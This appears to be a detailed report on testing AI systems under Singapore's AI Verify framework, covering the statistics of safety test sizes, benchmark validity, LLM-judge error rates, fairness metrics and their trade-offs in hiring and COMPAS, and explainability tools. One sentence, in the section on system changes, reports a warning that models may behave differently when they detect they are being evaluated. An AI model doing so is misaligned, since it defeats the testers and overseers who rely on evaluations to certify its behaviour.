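IMDA suggests at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one. That is enough to find common problems but often too few to tell whether an application meets a threshold. For example, an application whose true rate of safe responses is 90% has about an 11% chance of scoring 95% or more on 50 prompts, but almost no chance of doing so on 1,600.

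An application that produces no illegal content on 200 prompts passes a hard gate with a threshold of zero, but its true failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 1.5%. IMDA acknowledges that an application may pass and still produce such content in rare cases.

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but test prompts often aren't. Goh and colleagues created a harder set of 33,600 prompts by applying attack templates to their 1,600 basic ones, an average of 21 variants each. A chatbot that handles one variant safely will probably handle many other variants of the same basic prompt safely, so the larger set contains much less information than 33,600 unrelated prompts would.

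The right margin of error also depends on which accuracy the tester wants to estimate. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The formula above is for the wider population. The margin for the benchmark questions alone is smaller, because it reflects only variation in the model's answers to them. One model can therefore be clearly better than another on a benchmark without being clearly better on similar questions in general.

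### The Starter Kit's 10,000 prompts

In a footnote, IMDA states that "detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence" would take roughly 10,000 prompts per risk category. If each prompt independently has a 0.01% chance of causing a failure, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* prompts is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. With 10,000 prompts, that chance is about 63%. Reaching 99.99% requires ln(0.0001)/ln(0.9999) prompts, or about 92,000.

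The footnote cites the AI Verify Foundation's report on the Global AI Assurance Pilot, where the figure appears in a guest article by Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI. The wording is nearly identical, with "catching" in place of "detecting". Mohiuddin doesn't show a calculation or give "confidence" a special meaning, so the figure looks like a mistake that IMDA carried over from the article. It may come from the fact that 10,000 prompts would produce one failure on average.

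Both documents use the number to argue that testers can't find very rare failures just by running more prompts, and correcting it strengthens that point. But a company that ran 10,000 prompts and saw no failures would be wrong to claim 99.99% confidence, because even 95% confidence would take about 30,000 prompts.

### From a score to a claim about the system

Suppose a chatbot scores 95% on Litmus, and its owner claims that it responds safely to about 95% of the attacks it faces in use. The score supports that claim only if the Litmus prompts are representative of those attacks, the metric matches what people mean by a safe response, the evaluator labels the responses correctly, and the chatbot hasn't changed since the test. Running more prompts of the same kind would reduce the margin of error but wouldn't make any of these conditions more likely to be true.

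The best argument for technical tests is that they can prove an organisation wrong about its own system. A company may believe that its chatbot never gives medical advice, and have a policy that forbids it, but a tester might still get it to recommend a dose. This kind of result is hard to dispute, because even an unusual prompt can disprove the company's belief, and a person can read the reply to confirm that the evaluator was right. A failed test is therefore usually better evidence of a problem than a passed test is of safety.

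Tests are also useful for comparisons, even when the absolute score is doubtful. If two versions of a chatbot answer the same prompts and the same evaluator marks them, many flaws in the test will affect both scores similarly. An outsider with access to the system can also repeat the test. Goh and colleagues report that testing two chatbots before launch revealed risks early enough for the developers to deal with them.

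### Whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest

"Construct validity" is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025, not the GovTech paper with the same main title), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Nearly all had at least one weakness. Of the benchmarks that defined what they were measuring, almost half used a contested definition, for example of "harmlessness". Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others couldn't easily tell a real difference between models from noise.

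Most of these benchmarks measured capabilities, not safety, but reviews of safety benchmarks have reached similar conclusions. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. They recommend better probabilistic metrics and closer attention to what benchmarks can't measure.

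A badly chosen metric can give a good score to a system that does nothing useful. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) analyses R-Judge, a benchmark in which models read records of AI agents' behaviour and label each one safe or unsafe. Its main metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model finds). Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that labels everything unsafe has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 × 1/(0.527 + 1), or 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models compared, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The program's balanced accuracy, which weights both kinds of record equally, would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

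A safety score may also partly measure general capability. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites earlier work by Ren and colleagues, who found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A newer model could therefore score higher on "safety" mainly because it understands the questions better. Averages make this harder to notice. HELM Safety, for example, combines five benchmarks into one number that is commonly read as a measure of how safe a model is. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) argues that validity is easier to assess for a single dataset in such a collection, which is a good reason for testers to report the separate scores.

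Even a well-designed benchmark becomes less useful once its questions are public, because developers may train models on them, deliberately or not. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes NIST's response, a programme that tests models on datasets their developers haven't seen, beginning with image analysis. Organisations can get some of the same benefit by writing their own prompts and keeping them private, which also lets them match the prompts to their users.

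### How often LLM judges are wrong

Studies of LLM judges have produced very different results, depending on what the judges had to assess. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, found that LLM judges reproduced human labels fairly consistently. But three of the four judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses. One of the three, Fanar, missed between 14 and 20 violations for every acceptable response it wrongly flagged when its instructions contained no examples. ChatGPT wrongly flagged acceptable responses more often than it missed violations.

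Judges do much worse when the tested system is under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges performed close to chance on a human-labelled dataset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses to adversarial prompts. Attacks can produce strange, garbled text, and a judge that works well on one model's normal replies may misjudge it. This is a serious problem for red teaming, where such text is common.

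Smaller changes to the tested system can also affect a judge's accuracy. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a human annotator checked a Claude Sonnet 3.5 judge on 855 pairs of responses. The judge agreed with the annotator about 95% of the time when the tested system had no memory of earlier tasks, but only 87% when it did. On the responses with memory, the judge's errors were 112 false alarms and two misses, so it made the system look less safe than it was.

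Errors of this size can easily change whether an application passes. Suppose a chatbot responds safely to 92% of the Litmus prompts, and the judge's only error is to miss half of the unsafe responses. The reported score will be 96%, which meets the default threshold. If the chatbot instead responds safely to 98% of the prompts, and the judge's only error is to wrongly flag 5% of the safe responses, the score will be about 93%, and the chatbot will fail. The margin of error on 1,600 prompts is about 1 point in both cases, but it doesn't account for the judge's errors.

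The standard remedy is to have people label a representative sample of responses and compare their labels with the judge's. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends this. It also recommends using several judges and measuring how often they agree. The Network's members include Singapore, the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia. The sample should come from the system under test, because the research above suggests that a judge's accuracy on one system may not carry over to another. Newer judges may well be more accurate than the ones in these studies, but an organisation has to compare their labels with people's to find out.

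### When the system changes

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) describes evaluation results as time-bound because AI systems can change, and so can the conditions around them. A loan model that hasn't changed can still become less accurate when interest rates rise and different people start applying.

Applications built on language models can change in more ways. The same model may perform differently depending on which company runs it, so the Network advises testers to record the provider, the model version and all the settings. It also warns that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being evaluated, in which case the system will behave differently for users than it did in the test as soon as it is released.

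IMDA recommends repeating the original tests after a significant change, such as a new underlying model or new standing instructions. For routine reviews, it considers a smaller, targeted set of prompts sufficient. A smaller set takes less work to run but detects only large changes. If an application scored 95% on 1,600 prompts at launch and 91% on a sample of 100 a year later, the drop could easily be due to chance, and the organisation would need to run more prompts to find out.

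## Fairness: choosing a metric and measuring it

A fairness test of a traditional AI model begins like an accuracy test, but the tester counts the results separately for each group, such as men and women. The groups nearly always differ on some measure, so the organisation has to decide which differences matter.

### The confusion matrix and the parity metrics

Suppose an employer uses a model to recommend job applicants. A qualified applicant is a true positive (TP) if the model recommends them and a false negative (FN) if it rejects them. An unqualified applicant is a false positive (FP) if the model recommends them and a true negative (TN) if it rejects them. The counts of these four outcomes form the confusion matrix. A parity metric measures how much a rate calculated from these counts differs between groups.

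| Metric | Rate for each group | What the rate means here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True positive rate (TPR) parity | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of qualified applicants whom the model recommends |
| False positive rate (FPR) parity | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of unqualified applicants whom the model recommends |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) parity | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of recommended applicants who are qualified |
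| Negative predictive value (NPV) parity | TN / (TN + FN) | Share of rejected applicants who are unqualified |
| Disparate impact, or impact ratio | (TP + FP) / all applicants | Share of all applicants whom the model recommends; the metric is one group's share divided by another's |

A model satisfies "equalised odds" if it has both TPR parity and FPR parity.

IMDA lists ten metrics in the AI Verify Toolkit, and the table covers five of them. Four of the others are each 1 minus a rate in the table, so the gap between two groups is the same size on both metrics. For example, the false negative rate is 1 minus the TPR. The last one, equal parity, compares the number of people selected instead of the share.

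The formulas above are IMDA's. The AI Verify Foundation's online guide to choosing a metric swaps two of the definitions. It describes the false negative rate as the share of errors among actual negatives, and the false positive rate as the share of errors among actual positives. A company that relied on the guide could mistake a model that is too strict with one group for one that is too lenient.

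Disparate impact has the best-known threshold. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains that this threshold comes from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, which counts a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. IMDA treats such a result as a reason to investigate further.

### A worked example

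Two groups of 1,000 people apply for jobs. Group A has 500 qualified applicants and group B has 200. In both groups, the model recommends 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False negatives | 100 | 40 |
| False positives | 50 | 80 |
| True negatives | 450 | 720 |
| TPR | 80% | 80% |
| FPR | 10% | 10% |
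| PPV | 400/450 = 88.9% | 160/240 = 66.7% |
| NPV | 450/550 = 81.8% | 720/760 = 94.7% |
| Selection rate | 45% | 24% |

The model satisfies equalised odds exactly, but it fails PPV parity by 22 points, and its impact ratio is 24/45, or 0.53, well below four-fifths. The employer could truthfully report that qualified applicants have the same chance of being recommended in either group, while a critic could truthfully report that applicants from group A are almost twice as likely to be recommended overall.

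NPV gives yet another result. About 18% of the rejected people in group A were qualified, compared with 5% in group B, so group A seems to be disadvantaged on this metric.

### Why the metrics disagree

The cause is the base rate, *p*, which is the share of a group that is qualified: 50% in group A and 20% in group B. For every qualified person the model recommends, the number of unqualified people it recommends is

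FP/TP = (1 − *p*)/*p* × FPR/TPR.

FP/TP also equals (1 − PPV)/PPV. Substituting this and rearranging gives an identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to explain a dispute about risk scores in American courts:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their FPRs have to differ, unless both FPRs are zero.

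The selection rate also depends on the base rate *p*, because it equals *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR. When the groups have the same TPR and FPR, the gap between their selection rates is the difference in their base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). In the example, this is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percentage points.

The employer could try to satisfy one of the failed metrics, but this would worsen the results on others. Each cell in the table below gives the value for group A first and group B second.

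| System | TPR | FPR | PPV | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 80%, 80% | 10%, 10% | 89%, 67% | 45%, 24% | 0.53 |
| Fewer false positives in group B, to equalise PPV | 80%, 80% | 10%, 2.5% | 89%, 89% | 45%, 18% | 0.40 |
| More selections from group B, including everyone qualified | 80%, 100% | 10%, 31% | 89%, 44% | 45%, 45% | 1.00 |
| Perfect predictions | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% | 50%, 20% | 0.40 |

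Equalising PPV makes the impact ratio worse. A model that never makes a mistake also makes it worse, because it selects exactly the qualified people, and group B has fewer of them. An employer therefore can't use the four-fifths rule to determine whether the model is inaccurate or the groups differ in their recorded qualifications.

### The impossibility results and their conditions

Chouldechova examined a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of the Black defendants reoffended within two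 years, compared with 39% of the white defendants. Because these base rates were so far apart, a score that satisfied Northpointe's metric could not also satisfy ProPublica's.

Chouldechova calculated that equalising the false positive rates while keeping the same PPV would have meant failing to flag about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores expressed as probabilities. They considered three conditions:

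- Among people with a score of, say, 70%, 70% turn out to be positive cases, in each group separately (calibration).
- Positive cases have the same average score in both groups.
- Negative cases have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. This is true of any method of assigning scores, including human judgement.

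For yes-or-no decisions, the exception is a little wider, because a model with no false positives can also equalise TPR, FPR and PPV. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is too strict when it restates Chouldechova's result as requiring equal base rates or a perfect classifier. If the employer's model recommended 80% of the qualified applicants in each group and nobody else, all three metrics would match, although the model would miss one qualified applicant in five. NPV would differ, and only perfect predictions would equalise that as well.

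Equal selection rates conflict with equalised odds too. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) shows that both can hold only if the base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR. In the paper's invented mortgage example, one classifier achieves both by approving 30% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't, which is no better than choosing at random.

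The most common reply is that exact parity is unnecessary. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) argues for accepting small differences. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes tests on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to parity on several supposedly incompatible metrics.

How well this works depends on the base rates. If the employer's groups had base rates of 51% and 39%, as in the COMPAS data, the same TPR of 80% and FPR of 10% would give PPVs of 89% and 84% and an impact ratio of 0.82, just enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule. With base rates of 50% and 20%, at least one of these measures must differ widely between the groups. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that approximate parity on all three of their conditions requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. An organisation should therefore compare base rates before it sets a fairness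 threshold.

Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair. If the data for two groups differ at all, a model can satisfy every criterion on the list and still violate one that isn't on it. Some of those violations would be harmless, because the theorem covers any difference between the groups, relevant or not. Even so, satisfying ten metrics is evidence about ten rates, and a company shouldn't present it as proof of fairness in general.

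### The fairness decision tree

A tester can't choose among these metrics by looking at the model. In AI Verify, the organisation documents its strategy for selecting metrics under a process check, item 7.5.1. The AI Verify Foundation suggests using a decision tree it adapted from an earlier tool, Aequitas.

The user first defines the terms: the sensitive features, the opportunity at stake (such as a loan or a low interest rate), and who counts as qualified and unqualified for it. Three questions follow:

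1. **What is fair in this case?** The options are equal representation, a focus on wrong predictions and a focus on correct predictions.
2. **Whose outcome matters most?** The user might care most about qualified people who miss out, for instance, or about unqualified people who are selected.
3. **Does the final decision depend heavily on the model?** If a person reviews the recommendations, the tree leads to a rate among people who really are qualified or unqualified. If not, it leads to a rate among the model's positive or negative predictions.

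In the Foundation's example, an employer cares most about offering jobs to qualified people and has a person review the recommendations, so the tree leads to TPR parity. IMDA gives the same advice and adds that without a reviewer, PPV parity would be better.

For the same model and test data, the third answer determines the result of the worked example. If the employer has a reviewer, the metric is TPR parity and the gap is zero. If it doesn't, the metric is PPV parity and the gap is 22 points.

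There is a reasonable argument for this. A reviewer who looks at the recommended applicants can remove the unqualified ones but may never see the qualified people the model rejected, so equal treatment of those people matters more. However, the argument assumes that the reviewer really checks, and a company could get a better result just by claiming to have a reviewer.

Other uses call for different metrics. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates across groups for a medical screening test that leads to further checks. It suggests equal false positive rates for detention decisions, where a false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended.

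A company could also run every metric first and then answer the questions in a way that leads to the most flattering one. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) treats this as a form of deliberate deception. Item 7.5.1 makes it harder because the company has to give reasons, but the company doesn't have to record them before the test. The toolkit can include all the metrics in the report, not just the selected ones, and a reader should be suspicious of a report that leaves the others out.

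### Choosing the groups and consulting people

Under item 7.6.1, the organisation identifies its sensitive features and, where feasible, the privileged and unprivileged groups for each. The AI Verify Foundation gives religion, nationality, birthplace, gender and race as examples and refers companies to national rules such as the UK's Equality Act. The test will not reveal a disparity on a feature the organisation leaves out.

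Testing features one at a time can also miss problems. Suppose a model's TPR is 90% for single men and married women but 70% for married men and single women, with equal numbers of qualified people in each group. The TPR is then 80% for men, women, single people and married people, so testing gender and marital status separately would show no gap. The AI Verify Foundation's *Fairness Metrics Toolbox for Classification* describes how the software can combine several features to compare groups such as married women and married men.

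However, smaller groups make the results less certain. For TPR, the sample size is the number of qualified people in each group. The worked example has 500 in one group and 200 in the other, so the 95% margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/500 + 0.8 × 0.2/200), or 6.6 points. In groups of this size, a gap of 4 points, like the largest one in ABC Company's sample report, could easily be due to chance.

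Item 7.7.1 is about consulting affected communities, such as representatives of elderly or disabled people, on the correct definition of fairness. This consultation matters because the decision tree records only what the organisation considers fair. Rejected applicants might care more about selection rates than about the accuracy of the employer's predictions. But the item applies only "where feasible". The evidence is a record that consultations took place, so an organisation can mark Yes without changing its metric.

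### Different items for generative AI

The 2025 edition has 11 fairness items, and only five of them apply to both kinds of AI.

| Item | What the organisation does | Type of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7.1.1 | Chooses metrics and measures differences in error rates | Traditional |
| 7.2.1 | Runs benchmarks and red teaming for harms to people or groups | Generative |
| 7.3.1 | Carries out a counterfactual fairness assessment | Traditional |
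| 7.4.1 | Monitors changes in fairness metrics over the system's life | Both |
| 7.5.1 | Documents how it selects metrics | Traditional |
| 7.6.1 | Identifies sensitive features and groups | Traditional |
| 7.7.1 | Consults affected communities | Traditional |
| 7.8.1 | Checks how well the training data represent each group | Both |
| 7.9.1 | Watches for breaches of fairness thresholds and for actual harms after launch | Both |
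| 7.10.1 | Monitors metrics on the latest data | Both |
| 7.11.1 | Adjusts imbalanced training data, for example by adding cases from a minority group | Both |

This division causes a problem for employers that screen applicants with a language model. Under item 7.2.1, they would test the model with prompts designed to produce toxic or otherwise harmful output. A screening tool could pass such a test and still reject women more often than equally qualified men. Items 7.4.1 and 7.9.1 assume that the employer already has fairness metrics to monitor, but none of the items for generative AI covers choosing those metrics or deciding which groups to compare.

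IMDA's 2026 Starter Kit fills much of this gap by applying parity metrics to language model applications, provided the tester can turn each response into a clear decision, such as "recommended" or "not recommended". IMDA offers no standard benchmark for bias in decisions because the legitimate grounds for a decision vary widely between uses.

### Perturbation tests for decisions

All the parity metrics except disparate impact and equal parity need a correct answer for every test case, which employers often don't have. A perturbation test doesn't need correct answers. The tester changes a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the gender on a CV, and records whether the decision changes. Labour economists have long tested human employers this way, by sending out matched CVs with different names. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) proposes using language models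 to write the CVs, because it is too expensive to produce dozens of variants by hand for each type of job every time a developer retrains a model.

IMDA recommends three kinds of change:

- **Direct changes** alter a stated characteristic, for example from "female" to "male".
- **Proxy cues** reveal a characteristic indirectly. In Singapore, "completed National Service" suggests that an applicant is a male citizen.
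- **Combined attributes** test for problems that appear only together, such as bias against women with caregiving responsibilities.

The simplest metric is the decision-flip rate, the percentage of decisions that change. For systems that give scores, the tester can also record how much each score changes. IMDA advises reading the explanations too, because a model may recommend a candidate both times but justify one recommendation with a stereotype.

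A low flip rate doesn't guarantee similar outcomes for different groups. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applied a perturbation test to a model built on the COMPAS data. The test flipped 2.7% of the decisions, but the impact ratio was 0.645, below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. A model that doesn't use race can still produce this pattern if its other inputs differ between racial groups.

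Flips can also go in both directions. In the same study, 8.0% of decisions flipped on a second dataset, Adult, but the person would have advanced if not for their protected characteristics in only 0.90% of decisions.

Testers sometimes apply the four-fifths rule to perturbation tests. Mind Interview, a company in Taiwan, sells a tool that scores interview answers. The testing firm Asenion checked the tool using invented candidates who gave the same answers but differed in gender and race. Asenion chose the rule to match guidance for New York City's bias-audit law. But four-fifths is a lenient threshold when the answers are identical. A tool could pass 50% of the men and 41% of the women and still meet the rule, with an impact ratio of 0.82, even though only gender could explain the difference.

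### A test of 14 language models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is the largest recent test of this kind. It used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, with four pairs of fictitious applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Each of 14 language models saw every applicant, one at a time, and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

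GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points, more than the 1.6 points that an earlier experiment found among human recruiters at 108 large American companies. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results were no longer significant after a correction for testing so many models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 other models tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

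The gap is not the same as the decision-flip rate, which can be calculated from the number of pairs with different decisions.

| Model | Gap | Pairs with different decisions | Decision-flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 points, favouring white names | 1,396 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.01 points, favouring Black names | 3,643 | 15.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 points, favouring Black names | 547 | 2.3% |

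For GPT-3.5-turbo, only the white-named applicant got an interview in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named applicant did in 443. The racial gap is the difference between these numbers divided by 24,024. Flips in opposite directions cancel out, so a model can have almost no gap even if the name changes many of its decisions. Gemma had the fewest flips of the newer models, at 547, so the name changed at least that many decisions for each of the four with no significant racial gap.

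Some of these flips may have little to do with race, because the models might react to particular names for other reasons. Comparing pairs of white names with each other would show how often that happens. But random reactions to names should cause about as many flips in one direction as in the other, so they wouldn't explain the gap for GPT-3.5-turbo. Its 1,396 flips split 953 to 443, which is extremely unlikely to be chance.

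Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how developers train models after the initial stage caused the reversal, but they didn't test this. They tested the models on their own with one standard prompt, so a hiring application with its own instructions and filters could behave differently. IMDA's advice to retest after a change of model matters because the bias can reverse. An employer that had adjusted its system to offset GPT-3.5-turbo's bias towards white names would have made the bias worse by keeping the adjustment after switching to GPT-4o-mini, which favours Black names.

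The size of a gap also means little without the overall selection rate. In a 2004 experiment described by Gao and colleagues, employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often than those with Black-sounding names. Because callbacks were rare, the gap was only about 3.2 percentage points, but the impact ratio was about 0.67. If a model selected 80% of one group and 77% of another, the gap would be nearly the same, but the ratio would be 0.96.

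### When the correct answers are unfair

The most serious objection to parity metrics is that most of them treat the recorded outcomes as correct. If past managers undervalued applicants from one group, the data will mark some qualified people as unqualified, and a model that repeats the mistake will score well. IMDA accepts this, saying that testing can establish only "algorithmic fairness" and that whether the ground-truth labels are fair is a separate, ethical question.

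Suppose that, in the worked example, group B really had 320 qualified applicants, but managers labelled 120 of them unqualified. The reported TPR would still be 80% in both groups, so the fairness test would show no gap. But if the model recommended 10% of those 120 people, as it does for everyone else labelled unqualified, it would recommend 160 + 12 = 172 of the 320, and group B's true TPR would be 54%.

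*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports the same effect in real hiring data, which Sariola and colleagues took from a large experiment on age discrimination. After they equalised the age groups' base rates, their models looked unbiased on conventional metrics, but they found a disparity of 10 percentage points when they corrected the biased labels in the test data.

Biased labels can even make a performance gap between groups appear to shrink when it is growing. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) deliberately corrupted the labels for one group in a set of face images. As the corruption increased, the measured gap fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%.

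One option is to measure disparate impact, which doesn't depend on the labels. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes comparisons of selection rates as especially useful where reliable outcomes are hard to obtain, as in employment and credit. But these comparisons also ignore real differences in qualifications, so an employer could satisfy the four-fifths rule by choosing applicants at random.

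Perturbation tests don't need labels either, and they provide direct evidence that a characteristic affects decisions. But if a model trained on biased labels has learned to undervalue, say, degrees from certain universities, changing the name on a CV won't reveal this bias.

A third reply is that some labels are much better than others. Bargh and colleagues regard loan repayment as a fairly objective outcome but advise caution with past hiring decisions. The COMPAS labels fall in between, because they record only the reoffending that the authorities detected. Chouldechova notes that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in one year. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the measured base rates will be wrong.

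Organisations can reduce label bias by choosing outcomes that depend less on human opinion and by checking the labels for bias. AI Verify covers this check under data governance in item 8.2.1. Lenders have an advantage because they can use repayment as the outcome, but they have no repayment records for the applicants they refused.

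## Explainability: feature attributions and documented reasons

Explainability concerns the reasons for a model's predictions, such as why it predicted that a refused loan applicant would default. A fairness test can count a lender's wrong refusals without revealing those reasons. The term "explainability" covers four different things.

| Meaning | Question about a loan model | AI Verify items |
| --- | --- | --- |
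| How the model works | Which inputs raise or lower the predicted risk across all applicants? | 2.1.1, and 2.2.1 through the choice of model |
| Why it gave one output | Why did this applicant get a predicted risk of 70%? | 2.1.1, if the tester uses a method that explains single cases |
| What the lender tells the applicant | Which reasons does the refusal letter give? | 1.1.4 |
| Whether the applicant understands it | Could the applicant work out what to change before applying again? | 1.1.3 and 1.1.6, in part |

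Items beginning with 1 belong to the transparency principle. Under 1.1.4, an organisation tells people which factors led to a decision. The AI Verify Foundation gives the example "You are being shown this product because you bought this item." The item doesn't require anyone to check such explanations against the model. A lender could give low income as the reason in its letters, find under 2.1.1 that postcode matters more, and still mark Yes on both items.

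Users' understanding gets the least attention. Item 1.1.6 covers reports that are clear enough for users to interpret the system's output. Item 1.1.3 suggests interviews and questionnaires to uncover misunderstandings, but it applies only to generative AI and concerns whether people know they are dealing with a machine.

### Shapley values

A feature attribution is a number for the part of a prediction assigned to one of the model's inputs, or features. Shapley values come from game theory, where they were first used to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. SHAP is a software package that computes these values for AI models, and the AI Verify Toolkit includes a version of it.

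Suppose a loan model uses only income and postcode, and predicts a 0.70 risk of default for one applicant. The software must also estimate what the model would predict without one or both of these inputs. It replaces each missing input with values from other applicants, known as the background data, and averages the resulting predictions.

| Inputs taken from the applicant | Predicted risk |
| --- | --- |
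| Neither | 0.30 |
| Income only | 0.50 |
| Postcode only | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.70 |

Adding income first raises the risk from 0.30 to 0.50, an increase of 0.20. Adding it after postcode raises the risk from 0.45 to 0.70, an increase of 0.25. The Shapley value for income is the average of the two, 0.225. For postcode, the increases are 0.15 and 0.20, so its Shapley value is 0.175. The two values add up to 0.40, the difference between the applicant's risk of 0.70 and the starting figure of 0.30.

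With *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is its average contribution over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here *S* runs over every set of features that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the average prediction when the features in *S* come from the applicant. A model with 20 features requires more than a million of these averages, so software often estimates the values from a sample.

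The result depends on the background data. Suppose a simple model lowers the predicted risk by 0.01 for every extra $1,000 of income, and an applicant earns $40,000. If people in the background data earn $60,000 on average, income adds 0.20 to this applicant's predicted risk. If they earn $45,000 on average, income adds 0.05 for the same applicant and model.

The AI Verify Foundation's *SHAP Toolbox* leaves the choice of background data to the tester and gives 25 as an example of how many samples to use. With only 25 samples, if the model's predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% margin of error on the starting figure is 1.96 × 0.2/√25, or about 0.08.

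The toolbox has a global mode, which covers the whole dataset, and a local mode, which explains one case chosen at random. It has no setting for selecting a particular applicant, so a lender that wanted to explain a disputed refusal would need a workaround, such as a test file containing only that applicant.

### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

The toolkit's other two methods show how predictions change as one feature changes. For a partial dependence plot (PDP), the software gives every applicant the same income, keeps their other details unchanged, and averages the predictions. It repeats this for a range of incomes and draws a line through the averages.

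To compute accumulated local effects (ALE), the software divides the range of incomes into small intervals. For each interval, it takes only the applicants whose incomes fall there and calculates how much their predictions would change if their incomes moved from the interval's lower end to its upper end. It averages these changes within each interval, then adds up the averages from one interval to the next.

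The two methods give curves of the same shape if income is unrelated to the other features. If income is correlated with them, the PDP includes unrealistic applicants. Suppose a model's predicted risk is 0.05 times the loan-to-income ratio, incomes are spread evenly from $20,000 to $100,000, and everyone borrows three times their income, so the average loan is $180,000.

- **PDP:** With everyone's income set to $20,000, the average risk is 0.05 × 180/20 = 0.45. At $100,000 it is 0.05 × 180/100 = 0.09. Income seems to reduce the risk by 0.36.
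- **ALE:** Near $20,000, the software uses only people who borrow about $60,000, and near $100,000 only people who borrow about $300,000. With very small intervals, the changes add up to a reduction of 0.15 × ln(100/20), or 0.24.

The PDP makes income look 50% more influential because it includes people who earn $20,000 and borrow $300,000, although nobody like that applied. ALE avoids most such combinations, so it is usually the safer choice for lenders, whose data nearly always contain correlated features. The ALE curve can still be unreliable at incomes that few applicants have.

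### Results without a pass mark

An organisation can set a maximum error rate because lower is better, but higher or lower values from the explainability methods are not in themselves better or worse. The SHAP tool returns a list of attributions, while the AI Verify Foundation's *Partial Dependence Plot* tool pairs each feature value with the corresponding average prediction. An attribution of 0.175 to postcode is no better or worse than one of 0.10 until somebody decides how much postcode should matter.

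A company can make that decision. If its policy forbids the use of postcode, any attribution to postcode reveals a problem. Most lenders would also worry about the high rankings of age, gender and race in ABC Company's sample report. Attributions also help find mistakes, such as a model's reliance on an applicant's file number. But a low attribution for gender doesn't prove that a model is fair, because other features may act as proxies for gender.

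### Running a tool and documenting a choice

AI Verify has two explainability items. Item 2.1.1 applies only to traditional AI, and an organisation completes it by running a tool that calculates how much each feature contributes to the model's predictions. The stated outcome is to help users understand what drives the model, but the only evidence required is the tool's output, so a lender can mark Yes even if none of its loan officers has seen that output.

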